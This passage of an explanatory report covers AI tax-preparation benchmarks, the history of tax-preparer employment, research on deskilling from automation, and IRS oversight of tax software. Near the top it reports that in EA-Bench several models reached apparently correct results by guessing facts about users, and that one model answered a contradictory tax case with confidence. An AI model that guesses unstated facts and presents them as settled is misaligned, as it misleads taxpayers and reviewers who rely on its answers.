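A newer test, *TaxLab* from Columbia University's DAPLab, includes some of that work. It has 55 invented taxpayers whose 2025 returns cover 63 tax issues. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, receives part of the taxpayer's information, a collection of IRS guidance and a blank workbook for the return. It must get the rest of the information by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. A certified public accountant reviewed every case and its correct return.

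Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the strictest measure, getting every checked entry right in 64.0 percent of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final result in 81.8 percent. The stronger models made most of their remaining mistakes on a few issues. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was wrong on the medical and dental deduction 5.2 times as often as on average, so people with large medical bills would face far more risk than the overall score suggests. The results don't show how many mistakes came from failing to ask for facts and how many from misapplying rules.

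Removing facts on purpose gives a cleaner test. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) starts from 91 short tax cases with known answers. In some versions, the researchers deleted a necessary figure, such as income, so that no dollar answer was justified. In others, they inserted a contradiction. On one case, GPT-5 mini gave the correct tax of $6,621 and declined to answer when the income was missing. But when the case described the taxpayer as filing both jointly and separately, it answered $6,621 again. This is one example from a small model, but it shows that a model can notice a missing fact without noticing a contradiction.

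*EA-Bench* (2026), a test of office tasks unrelated to tax, found that several models got apparently correct results by guessing facts about the user. On a tax return, the common answer is the guess most likely to go unnoticed. A model might assume that a child lives with the parent who is asking, which would be right for most families but wrong in the same way for many parents like Nina, whose son divided the year between two homes. A test based on typical families would show little of this error.

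The order of difficulty is similar in professional work. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a September 2026 test of corporate tax research with 193 questions, the best of 18 models scored 77.64 percent. Calculation was the easiest category, and choosing the governing rules and producing filings were the hardest. Another AI model graded the answers, so the exact score is less certain than the order of the categories.

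Testers could apply the method of comparing related returns to these conversations. They could give a model Nina's story twice, once with the 14 nights at camp and once without, and check whether it asks where the boy would otherwise have slept. Rewording the story ten ways would show how much the advice varies. If the model never asked about the camp nights, its advice would be biased against every parent in her position.

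## What happened to the people who prepare returns

Paid preparers still e-file more than half of American returns, about forty years after home software began doing the arithmetic. Software may still have changed their work in several ways, though employment statistics record only the lost jobs. It replaces a task when an H&R Block employee lets the program look up figures in the tax table. It replaces a job when enough customers switch to TurboTax that the office hires one fewer person for February. It moves work to the customer, unpaid, when someone at home types in the W-2 that the employee used to enter.

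The number of preparers needed equals the number of returns, times the share of filers who pay for help, times the hours a preparer spends on each return, divided by the hours a preparer works in a year. Software reduces the hours per return, and home software also reduces the share of filers who pay. Population growth increases the number of returns, and if software makes paid help cheaper, the share who pay can rise too. So software can take over much of the work on each return while the number of preparers stays the same.

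### The 2013 forecast

In a well-known forecast, *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They gave tax preparers 0.99 and ranked them 695th from least to most exposed, with telemarketers at 702nd.

Frey and Osborne began by labeling 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to find which characteristics went with those labels, using nine measures of how much a job demands things like finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. Tax preparers were not among the 70, so the model estimated their score from a description of the job. Frey and Osborne had labeled accountants and auditors as automatable, and the model gave that job a score of 0.94.

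Frey and Osborne's 0.99 is their estimate of the probability that computers could do preparers' work, not the share of preparers who would lose their jobs. They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would go, and they noted that cheap labor, regulation or public resistance might delay automation. They also left out the case where a computer takes over some tasks and frees workers for others. But they expected that occupations with high scores could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", and that period is now more than half over.

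Other writers made stronger claims. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of such forecasts quotes a claim that the leading tax program let a machine do the work of "hundreds of thousands of human tax preparers". By the bureau's figures, the occupation had never reached 100,000 jobs.

### Jobs and pay since 2002

The table shows how many tax preparers BLS has found in its survey of employers, and the pay of the one in the middle.

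| Survey | Employed tax preparers | Median pay for a full-time year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 54,330 | $25,630 |
| May 2011 | 59,180 | $32,320 |
| May 2019 | 66,670 | $43,080 |
| May 2020 | 62,600 | $44,300 |
| May 2023 | 81,650 | $49,010 |
| May 2025 | 76,480 | $54,920 |

The number of employed preparers rose 29 percent between 2011 and 2025, a period that starts two years before the forecast. Their median pay more than doubled from 2002 to 2025 while consumer prices rose a little under 80 percent, so its purchasing power grew by about a fifth. The latest median, from BLS (2026), works out at $26.40 an hour, compared with $24.51 for all occupations and $40.23 for accountants and auditors.

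The survey's annual pay figures assume 2,080 hours of work, but a preparer who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks at $26.40 an hour earns about $12,700. The survey's definition of a tax preparer has also changed. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* limited the occupation to people without the background or responsibilities of an accredited or certified public accountant. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* excluded only those who work as accountants or auditors, which may have added some better-qualified and better-paid people.

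Small year-to-year changes mean little. The BLS count for 2019 had a standard error of 2.8 percent, so the true number could easily have been 3,000 or 4,000 higher or lower. The fall from 2023 to 2025 is only slightly larger than that. The 30 percent jump from 2020 to 2023 is much too big to be sampling error, but BLS changed its estimation method in 2021, which may account for some of it.

The survey also leaves out the self-employed, who are an important part of this trade. A broader BLS count that includes them shows about 69,000 tax preparers in 2000, 95,800 in 2008 and 86,600 in 2018. *Tax Preparers*, a careers guide that relays BLS data, gives a figure of 95,800 for 2025, the same as in 2008.

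The broader count exceeded the survey of employers by about 35,000 people around 2008, about 22,000 in 2019 and about 19,000 in 2025. These differences are only rough estimates of the number of self-employed preparers, because the two counts also differ in other ways. But the number of employees rose over the decade in which the total fell, so most of the losses must have been among the self-employed.

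### The shrinking February peak

Tax preparation employs far more people in winter than in summer. In 2009, employment in the industry peaked at over 237,000 in February and fell below 44,000 in July, according to BLS's *Employment in tax preparation services* (2011). These figures cover everyone on the payroll at firms that mainly prepare returns, including receptionists and managers. They leave out the self-employed and the offices of certified public accountants.

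| Year | Jobs in February | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 162,999 | 75,198 |
| 2009 | 237,675 | 113,083 |
| 2019 | 166,502 | 96,719 |

The tax preparation industry grew by half between 2001 and 2009, when TurboTax and its rivals were already widely available. Over the next ten years, its February employment peak fell by 30 percent and its average employment over the year fell by 14 percent, because seasonal jobs disappeared much faster than year-round ones.

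Median pay may have risen partly because storefront chains stopped hiring their lowest-paid winter staff, which would increase the median even if nobody got a raise. The survey of employers can't show how much of this happened because BLS collects the data in May and November, outside the busiest months.

Some of the storefronts' work probably moved to accounting firms. The number of employed tax preparers, which includes those in accountants' offices, rose between 2009 and 2019, while employment in the tax preparation industry fell. BLS found that 96 percent of employed preparers worked in accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll firms in May 2023, but it groups these firms together, so the figure doesn't show how many worked in accounting firms alone.

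### Half as many preparers, as many returns

By a different count, the number of preparers appears to have fallen by almost half. Langetieg, Payne and Vigil, in *Return Preparer Industry Analysis*, used IRS records to count everyone who signed an individual return as its preparer, and found 1.23 million in 2004 and 0.66 million in 2013. The number of returns they prepared rose only slightly, from 78.6 million to 81.0 million, so the average per preparer went from 64 returns a year to 122.

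Much of this comes from duplicate records and changes in IRS rules, not software. Before 2011, a preparer who signed some returns with a Social Security number and others with a different number could appear twice in the data. The researchers merged most of these duplicates, but not all. From 2011, preparers had to register and pay an annual fee, and employees working under a registered preparer were supposed to let that person sign. The IRS also began to require electronic filing from anyone who expected to prepare more than a handful of returns.

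Between 2011 and 2013 the number of preparers fell by about 154,000, and people who had prepared fewer than five returns a year accounted for about 107,000 of that drop. More than 60 percent of preparers in this group did just one return, and some were probably helping friends or relatives. A $40 program could easily have replaced them, but a registration fee could also have driven them out, and the records don't show which happened. The number of preparers had already fallen by 20 percent between 2004 and 2010, before the new rules, while the number of preparers with the largest practices grew by 20 percent.

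These records also show that the official occupation covers only a small part of the trade. About 250,000 of the people who prepared returns in 2013 reported a professional credential, including 175,000 certified public accountants. BLS counts most of them as accountants, along with people who never work on tax returns. If software took tax work away from them, the count would barely change, because they could do audits or bookkeeping instead.

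### Why people kept paying

Paid preparers handled more returns in 2025 than in 2004 because the number of filers grew. Filers sent in 131 million individual returns in 2004 and 166 million in 2025. Preparers did about 60 percent of the returns in 2004, according to Langetieg and colleagues, and e-filed 53 percent in 2025. At the 2004 share they would have prepared about 99 million returns in 2025, but they e-filed 87.9 million. The move away from paid help therefore reduced their work by up to 11 million returns a year, although some of the missing returns were filed on paper and the two counts may differ slightly.

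The growing complexity of the tax code does not seem to be the main reason people kept paying preparers. If it were, simplifying the law should have driven customers away. The 2017 tax law roughly doubled the standard deduction, so far fewer people needed to itemize their deductions. In February 2019, during the first filing season under the new law, the preparation industry had 4 percent fewer jobs than a year earlier, but February jobs had fallen by 7 percent in 2017 with no such change in the law. GAO found that preparers did 53 percent of the returns that took the standard deduction in 2011, so many customers were already paying for help with fairly simple returns.

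The complexity of tax law must still matter to people like Nina, who does delivery work and whose son lives in two homes. But if Zelenak is right that easy programs let Congress write more complicated law, software is one cause of that complexity. Software may therefore have created some of the demand that kept preparers employed, even as it threatened their jobs.

Preparers also bought software, and by 2003 they did 97 percent of their returns on a computer. BLS describes a scale effect, in which a technology lowers the cost of a service, more people buy it, and the industry employs as many workers as before or more. The share of taxpayers who paid for help rose from 51 to 62 percent between 1993 and 2003, while computers were spreading through preparers' offices, which is consistent with a scale effect. Rising incomes and new tax credits could also explain the increase, and nobody seems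 to have measured how long a return took before and after preparers adopted software.

There is little sign of further labor savings after 2008. The broad BLS count was the same in 2008 and 2025, while the number of returns that preparers handled rose from 83.9 million to at least 87.9 million. That is about 5 percent more returns per person in 17 years, though accountants prepared an unknown share of the returns in both years.

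Some customers came to tax preparers for refund loans. Most lenders stopped offering these loans in 2010, but customers mostly stayed, perhaps because preparers quickly found a substitute. February jobs in tax preparation fell by 8 percent between 2010 and 2012, but they had started to fall a year before the change, and the number of prepared returns rose slightly, from 80.5 million to 81.4 million.

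Reassurance is harder to test. Reed and colleagues found that people trusted a professional more than any software, and the mistakes GAO found in its undercover visits suggest that this trust didn't depend on accuracy. A customer who receives a large refund and never hears from the IRS has no way of knowing that the refund was wrong. But the time saved could explain by itself why people pay. Guyton and colleagues estimated that customers saved about 23 hours a year, and a busy parent might pay $200 for that without needing any reassurance.

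In late 2017 Intuit began selling TurboTax Live, which lets customers talk to a tax expert, and it later added a service in which the expert does the whole return. Intuit already led the market for home tax software and could see where its users gave up. Its decision to pay for human experts suggests that the program did not meet everyone's needs, although Intuit may also have wanted to sell an expensive extra to nervous customers.

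Few of the tax experts who work for software companies appear in the statistics. BLS found that only 320 of 81,650 tax preparers worked for software publishers in May 2023. A survey in May misses seasonal staff, and BLS may count credentialed experts as accountants. Experts at software companies do the same job as traditional preparers, but for a different employer and often from home.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of tax software on preparers' jobs. Doing so would require comparing taxpayers who got good software early with similar taxpayers who got it later. Without that comparison, no one can say whether there would be 100,000 or 200,000 tax preparers today if nobody had ever sold tax software for home use.

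The 0.99 score has therefore been a poor guide to jobs so far. It may be a better guide to what computers can do, since language models can now write programs that calculate whole returns. Four of the nine measures behind the score concern dealing with people, including persuasion and social perceptiveness, so such a high score suggests the job description made preparers' work with customers look minor.

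Telemarketing, which received the same score, lost half its jobs between 2008 and 2018. But BLS attributes the decline mostly to do-not-call lists and caller ID, so it only weakly supports the forecast.

### What AI has changed so far

The best evidence on AI in accountants' work comes from bookkeeping. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms, using data from a company that sells AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week and moved about 8.5 percent of their time away from routine work. MIT Sloan says the freed time went to clients, forecasting and higher-level thinking, and CFO Dive reports that AI users also billed more hours.

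An accountant who supports 55 percent more clients in the same week spends about 35 percent less time on each. If every accountant did this and the number of clients stayed the same, the work would need about a third fewer accountants. The users Choi and Xie studied evidently filled the time with more work. But some of a firm's extra clients probably left another firm, and a study of the firms that gained would not show the jobs lost elsewhere. There may also be a selection effect, because accountants who take up new tools early may have been more productive to begin with.

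According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the system marked an answer as low-confidence. Junior staff were more likely to accept these answers, and they gained less from the system. A firm that saw these results would have a reason to hire fewer juniors.

In tax firms, AI tools read clients' documents, draft entries and letters, and flag figures that look wrong. A preparer then reviews the result. *Tax Preparers* repeats a claim that such tools save firms up to 30 percent of preparation time, citing Thomson Reuters, which sells them. The saving depends on how long the review takes. In DAPLab's test, the best model got every checked entry right on 64 percent of returns, so a preparer would need to find at least one mistake in about a third of drafts. A preparer who checks each draft against the original documents may save little time.

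The job figures don't yet show a clear effect from automation. In September 2025, CPA Trendlines' *Are Automation and AI Killing Entry-Level Jobs?* reported that the tax and accounting sector was losing jobs. Employment of nonsupervisory staff had fallen by 3.6 percent in a year, while supervisors' share of all jobs had risen from 9.3 to 9.7 percent, which implies that the number of supervisors rose slightly. One would expect this pattern if software took over beginners' work, but a shortage of young accountants or the movement of routine work to other countries would also produce it.

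A few months later the trend looked different. CPA Trendlines' *Tax Prep Wages and Salaries Hit 4-Year High* (2026) found that, as the filing season began, hourly earnings had risen roughly 4 to 6 percent in a year and employment had risen a few tenths of a percent. Employers would be unlikely to raise pay that fast if they expected to need far fewer people.

Returns filed in 2026 show no sudden move away from preparers. By early May, preparers had filed 53.4 percent of all e-filed returns, down from 53.7 percent at about the same point in 2025. That 0.3-point drop is close to the average yearly drop since 2004. Some of the people who left may have used a chatbot to help with their own return, but people left no faster than they had been leaving for TurboTax.

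BLS expects the number of tax preparers to keep growing, reaching 100,300 in 2035, up 4.7 percent from 2025. It projects 9,400 openings a year, most of them to replace people who leave. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows the whole economy adding 5.9 million jobs over the same ten years, an increase of 3.5 percent according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). BLS does project losses in some occupations that AI affects, including a 7.3 percent fall for computer programmers.

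These projections deserve only modest trust. BLS expected the number of tax preparers to rise 2.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, but it fell 9.7 percent. The previous year's projection, reproduced in O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*, was for 94,700 preparers in 2034, but the latest count for 2025 is already higher. Frey and Osborne have also argued that BLS projections lag behind technology.

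### What the record predicts for advisers

If advisers' work follows the same course, it will change long before most of them lose their jobs. Tax programs had taken over the arithmetic by the early 2000s, but employment in the preparation industry kept growing until 2009. The losses that followed were mainly among seasonal staff and self-employed preparers. In law or financial advice, the equivalent would be fewer temporary and junior posts and fewer sole practitioners, with larger firms doing more of the work. Total employment could look healthy for years while the profession became much harder to enter.

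The main objection to using preparers' past as a guide to their future is that tax software could calculate but not hold a conversation. It left explaining, listening and reassuring to people, and most explanations for preparers' survival depend on that. A language model can tell a customer why a credit shrank this year, at any hour and as often as the customer asks. Swider's participants expected a taxpayer to rely on a chatbot's advice only somewhat less than on an accountant's.

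The objection is strong, but it weakens if customers are mostly paying to save time. Recordkeeping took up more than half the time software users spent on their taxes in 2000, and a good conversation doesn't shorten it. A customer who hands over an envelope of receipts in March wants the preparer to handle everything. An AI agent with access to the customer's bank account and email could perhaps do that too, which would make it a much more serious competitor than a chatbot.

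Suppose that such agents cut the share of filers who pay a person from 53 to 40 percent, and that AI also lets the remaining preparers spend 35 percent less time on each return. Preparers' work would fall by about half. Either change alone would reduce it by about a quarter to a third. Tax software never had both effects at once on that scale, because the share of filers who paid for help was rising while preparers were computerizing.

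The share of returns done by paid preparers is the figure to watch, because the IRS publishes it every week of the filing season and it has moved by only about a third of a percentage point a year. The models that can write a nearly perfect tax program came out after the 2026 season. If millions of people trust them to prepare their entire return, the share should fall by several points in 2027 or 2028.

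## Does automation erode skill

A tax preparer can keep the same job for twenty years while software takes over more of the work. Whether this makes the preparer less skilled depends partly on what "deskilling" means, because writers use the word for three different changes.

Skill erosion can mean a fall in the skill that a job requires. Before computers, a clerk who filled in returns at a storefront office had to know which line each figure went on and how to read the tax tables. A clerk who types W-2s into a program doesn't need to know either, so the employer can hire someone with less training. In 1974 Harry Braverman, a writer on labor, described this as a strategy that managers use to cut costs and gain control.

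Skill erosion can also mean that a worker loses a skill they once had. An accountant who used to work out depreciation by hand starts using a program for it, and ten years later can't remember the steps.

The third meaning is that newcomers acquire less skill. A trainee who joins the accountant's office after it adopts the program never learns to do the calculation. The older accountants don't get worse at it, but once they retire, nobody in the office can do it.

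Each case requires different evidence. For the clerk, the relevant evidence is the skills employers demand and the wages they pay. The median pay of employed preparers has risen faster than prices since 2002, which is weak evidence against this kind of deskilling, though the rise may only reflect chains no longer hiring their lowest-paid staff. For the accountant, researchers would have to test the same person twice, years apart, without the software. For the trainee, they would need a comparison with similar trainees who learned without it.

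### Why lost skill might weaken review

The usual worry about deskilling is that people who no longer do a task can't check a machine that does it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People need practice to acquire a skill and to keep it.
2. Software takes that practice away.
3. Reviewers need the lost skill to catch the software's mistakes.
4. So people get worse at checking software as it takes over more of their work.

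*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on a long-standing finding in psychology that practice that feels hard because people have to recall things and correct their own errors often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly. But people also learn from explanations. In one experiment that Fan reviews, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without the assistant by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

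Some parts of a skill may also outlast others. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, distinguish knowing the rules of a task from knowing how to carry it out. An accountant who can no longer prepare a depreciation schedule may still remember that tax and accounting rules give different figures, which could be enough to notice when a report leaves out the difference.

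The objection to the second premise is that software frees time for harder work, which is also practice. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives the example of accounting software, which moved professionals from raw calculation to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Sigle, Muehlbacher and colleagues (2025) argue that tax auditors' technical knowledge keeps going out of date, so they must regularly learn new skills. Time spent keeping up an old skill then leaves less time for learning new ones. But people don't always spend the time they save on harder work. In Choi and Xie's study, accountants who used AI also took on more clients.

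The third premise fails for skills that reviewers no longer need. A reviewer doesn't have to be good at long multiplication to see that Nina's 5,000 delivery miles at 70 cents can't produce a deduction of $35,000. One program can also check another, as when Han and colleagues compared code written by a model with a reference program. The premise is stronger for omissions. A wrong number may look odd on the page, but only someone who knows the procedure will know to look for a missing step.

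Even if all three premises are true, weaker review doesn't necessarily lead to worse returns. If a program makes mistakes on 10 returns in 1,000 and a skilled reviewer catches eight, two wrong returns go out. If ten years later the program makes a mistake on only one return in 1,000 and the reviewer, now out of practice, catches one mistake in five, fewer than one wrong return in 1,000 goes out on average. Clients are better off even though the reviewer has become much worse. The reviewer's old skill would matter most if a change in the law introduced a new fault in the program, or if the program became unavailable.

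### The theory of technology dominance

Long before language models, accounting researchers worried that automation might erode skill. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published their theory of technology dominance in 1998. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) recall that the theory grew out of concern about the unintended consequences of knowledge-based systems, programs that apply stored expertise to a professional's decisions.

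As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues summarize the theory, professionals come to rely heavily on such a program when the task is complex, they know the program well, and it suits the way they think. The program then does the detailed work through which people build and maintain expertise, so the theory predicts that even highly experienced auditors can lose skill.

Researchers have tested the conditions for reliance more often than the loss of skill. Williams analyzed more than 4,900 transactions at an organization that used a decision program, and found that staff relied less on the program's more complex components. This finding challenges the assumption that people rely more on software as it becomes more sophisticated. But Williams measured reliance, and people can rely on a program without losing the ability to work without it. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2023) argue in *An Extension of the Theory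 of Technology Dominance* that advances in design have worsened some of the harmful effects and reduced some of the benefits.

*The Impact of Embedded Intelligent Agents on Tax-Reporting Decisions* (Masselli, Ricketts and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment on tax software that bears on the third premise. Participants completed a tax return on a computer, and some saw warnings about what might trigger an IRS audit. Novices who saw the warnings reported significantly more taxable income than novices who didn't. People who knew tax law reported about the same income with or without the warnings.

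Knowledge evidently helped people judge the program's output. If software eroded that knowledge, experienced people would probably start responding like the novices. Masselli and colleagues did not test this, because they compared two groups at a single moment and the novices had never had the knowledge to lose.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

The closest study of lost skill in tax work comes from a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call AccComp. They went there in November 2016 to ask how accountants felt about automation and learned by chance that three experienced accountants were struggling with a task that software had done for them until the previous year.

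The task was tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. Suppose a client buys a machine for €50,000. Its accounts might spread the cost evenly over ten years, at €5,000 a year, while the tax rules allow a deduction of €12,500 in the first year. The accountant has to record the €7,500 difference and track it until the two sets of figures agree again. With hundreds of assets and rules that change often, an error can build up for years and be very hard to trace.

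In 2008 AccComp bought a program to calculate depreciation. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program calculated the figures, produced a report laid out like the tax form, and suggested replies to questions from the tax office. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed. It worked so well that the accountants stopped checking the reports, and one of them pasted its suggested replies into her answers to the tax office.

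The firm had taken some precautions. It appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others, but it didn't assess what the others knew or require them to attend outside courses. The program could also explain each calculation, but the accountants rarely used that feature.

In 2015 managers replaced the program to simplify the firm's computer systems. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The colleague who had kept up with the rules was unhappy with the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old program had recorded them automatically and some of the accountants hadn't known the step existed. The firm had to hire consultants from the program's maker to correct the reports.

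The accountants then retrained by working out the old program's method from its files, studying the law, solving example cases in workshops and attending courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

All three kinds of deskilling appear in this firm. A sales manager at the program's maker said people could use it with quite limited knowledge of the subject, so the job required less skill. Sue, who had long experience with fixed assets, said she had become unsure how to do the task, so she had lost skill. Amy and Mary joined the department around the time the program arrived. They knew the standard cases but never mastered the harder ones, so they had partly failed to acquire the skill.

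The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the firm. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the seven years, and people going through a difficult change may overrate how good they used to be. Some of their trouble may also have come from the unfamiliar new system. But the missing depreciation entries were errors that outsiders noticed, which makes the accountants' story more believable.

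The case supports the first two premises better than the third. According to the accountants, the program made no mistakes, so they had none to miss. They could not work without it, but that is a different problem from failing to review its work. Still, accountants who sent reports off unread would have missed any mistake. The firm also may not have been wrong to buy the program, since it got seven years of faster and more accurate work and rebuilt much of the skill in about two years.

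### Endoscopists who work with AI

Medicine has better measurements of how much skill experienced workers keep. A standard measure of how well a doctor searches the colon during a colonoscopy is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centers used the system on some dates and not on others, and the researchers looked only at examinations done without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months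 after.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in detection. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The doctors were also busier in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Counting examinations with AI, the study includes 1,382 colonoscopies from that period, 74 percent more than from the earlier one. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies that don't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

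*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because it doesn't need laboratory confirmation.

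| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. Among individual doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The results can't rule out a small loss, since the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent.

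Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team suggests that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and the loss may fade once doctors stop using it altogether. AI may also not have helped the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

A preparer who uses software every day and occasionally has to work something out by hand is more like the Polish doctors. AccComp's accountants had to manage without their program, as the Norwegian doctors did, but the accountants did not recover quickly. One likely reason is that the doctors kept examining patients themselves while they had AI, whereas the accountants had stopped doing the calculation.

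### Learning with a language model

Most of the recent experiments concern the skill newcomers acquire, and many involve programmers. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, more than half of them with at least seven years' experience, and gave them two tasks with a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

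The group that used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship program included the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

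How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Four participants had it write everything, finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, about as high as people without AI. These groups are small, and the participants chose their own approach, so the seven may have scored higher because they were more eager to learn.

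*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 55 students. Right after the session, 85 percent of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 percent of those who used it. Two days later the figures were 65 and 45 percent. The students without AI worked nearly twice as long on one task, which may be why they remembered more. Recalling a line of code is also a poor test of whether someone can write code.

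In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. People chose whether to ask, so some of this gap may exist because weaker solvers were more likely to ask for help.

Fan's review includes larger trials, and they point in both directions.

| Participants | Kind of help | Result later, without AI |
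|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school math students | A chatbot with no restrictions | Exam scores 17% lower |
| The same trial, another group | A chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
| 1,222 people in several trials | An AI assistant | About 0.42 standard deviations lower, mainly among people who asked for solutions |
| 120 people | A chatbot with no restrictions | 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
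| 211 people | An AI assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher, mainly among people who asked for explanations |

The high-school trial is the most useful of these because the researchers assigned students to get either solutions or hints from AI. In practice sessions, students given solutions did 48 percent better than students without AI, and students given hints did 127 percent better. A teacher who saw only those scores would have thought both groups were learning. Fan concludes that the effect on unassisted ability can be clearly negative or clearly positive, and that nobody has shown an effect across a whole population.

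Conventional tax software, like the chatbot that gives solutions, never has users try the problem first. A language model could prompt a trainee to work out whether Nina's son is her qualifying child and then comment on the answer. But AccComp's accountants ignored a function that would have explained their program's work, so a learning feature may do little for trainees unless the firm makes them use it.

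These experiments also can't measure the learning that junior workers lose when they work less with experts. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, told Communications of the ACM that AI lets senior engineers work faster, while younger workers, who benefit from working with experts, lose out. A trainee at a tax firm might miss the conversations in which an experienced preparer explains why a client's mileage looks too high. A one-hour experiment with a chatbot doesn't replace or remove those conversations.

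### What no one has measured in tax

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) distinguished between programmers who look equally good with AI by linking 10,419 users of a competitive programming website, followed from 2018 to 2025, to the entry lists of two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute for practice.

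Accountants and enrolled agents can face something similar in their professional exams, but unenrolled preparers need no exam in most states. People usually take these exams at the start of a career, so the scores may reflect the skill of trainees but not of accountants twenty years into their careers.

GAO's undercover visits to tax preparers don't provide the missing baseline. GAO used different cases in 2006 and 2014, and by then almost all preparers were already using computers. A baseline would have to come from the 1980s or earlier. The worst mistakes also concerned cash tips and where a child lived. Software had never taken over those judgments, so the mistakes are weak evidence that it eroded preparers' skill.

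Even less is known about taxpayers' own understanding. Far fewer people prepare their returns by hand now than in 1993, so fewer get practice. But half of filers were already paying someone to prepare their returns then, and many of those who worked by hand may have learned to follow the form's instructions without understanding the law behind them. To show a decline, researchers would need answers from similar taxpayers to the same questions before and after software spread, and no one appears to have collected them.

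Automation could therefore plausibly erode skill in tax work, and accountants at one firm describe this happening, but no one has measured a decline across the profession. The IRS's figures would not show one. While AccComp had its program, its reports were correct and the tax office asked fewer questions than before. The loss of skill became visible only when managers took the program away.

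## Who checks the answer and who pays for a mistake

The accountants at AccComp could rely on their program's reports without checking them because its makers kept it correct. Many taxpayers likewise depend on tax software and know too little to check its work, so someone else has to. If the return is still wrong, the taxpayer usually pays.

People use the word "oversight" for three different safeguards. Testing means entering invented returns and comparing the results with the right answers before the public uses a program. Review means reading a single return, as Nina or an accountant might, to check whether it fits her circumstances. Liability determines who loses money when the IRS finds a mistake. A program that passes every test can still ask Nina a misleading question about her son, and she may owe a penalty even if she reviews her answers carefully.

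### Testing the program

The IRS requires tax software to pass an acceptance test. As GAO described it in 2009, the test checks that the program calculates correctly, uses current tax rates, and sends returns the IRS's computers can read. It doesn't check whether the program's questions and explanations lead users to a correct return. IRS officials had no plans to review that guidance, partly because they relied on the companies' own testing.

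The IRS ran the test only before the filing season. Every industry representative GAO interviewed thought that testing during the season mattered too, because Congress sometimes changes the law late. During the season, the IRS tracked how many of each company's returns its computers rejected, and it sent each company a "report card" at the end. Rejections can reveal a mismatched Social Security number but not a wrong answer about where a child slept. The test could also miss faults in the files. H&R Block's program had presumably passed it before the 2013 season, but that season the program sent blank fields that delayed 600,000 refunds.

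GAO found that the IRS had no general legal authority to oversee tax software companies. The IRS has some influence because it can decide what a return must contain and whether people must file it electronically. But it had improved the guidance in programs only case by case, as with the preset "no" answer to the question about foreign bank accounts.

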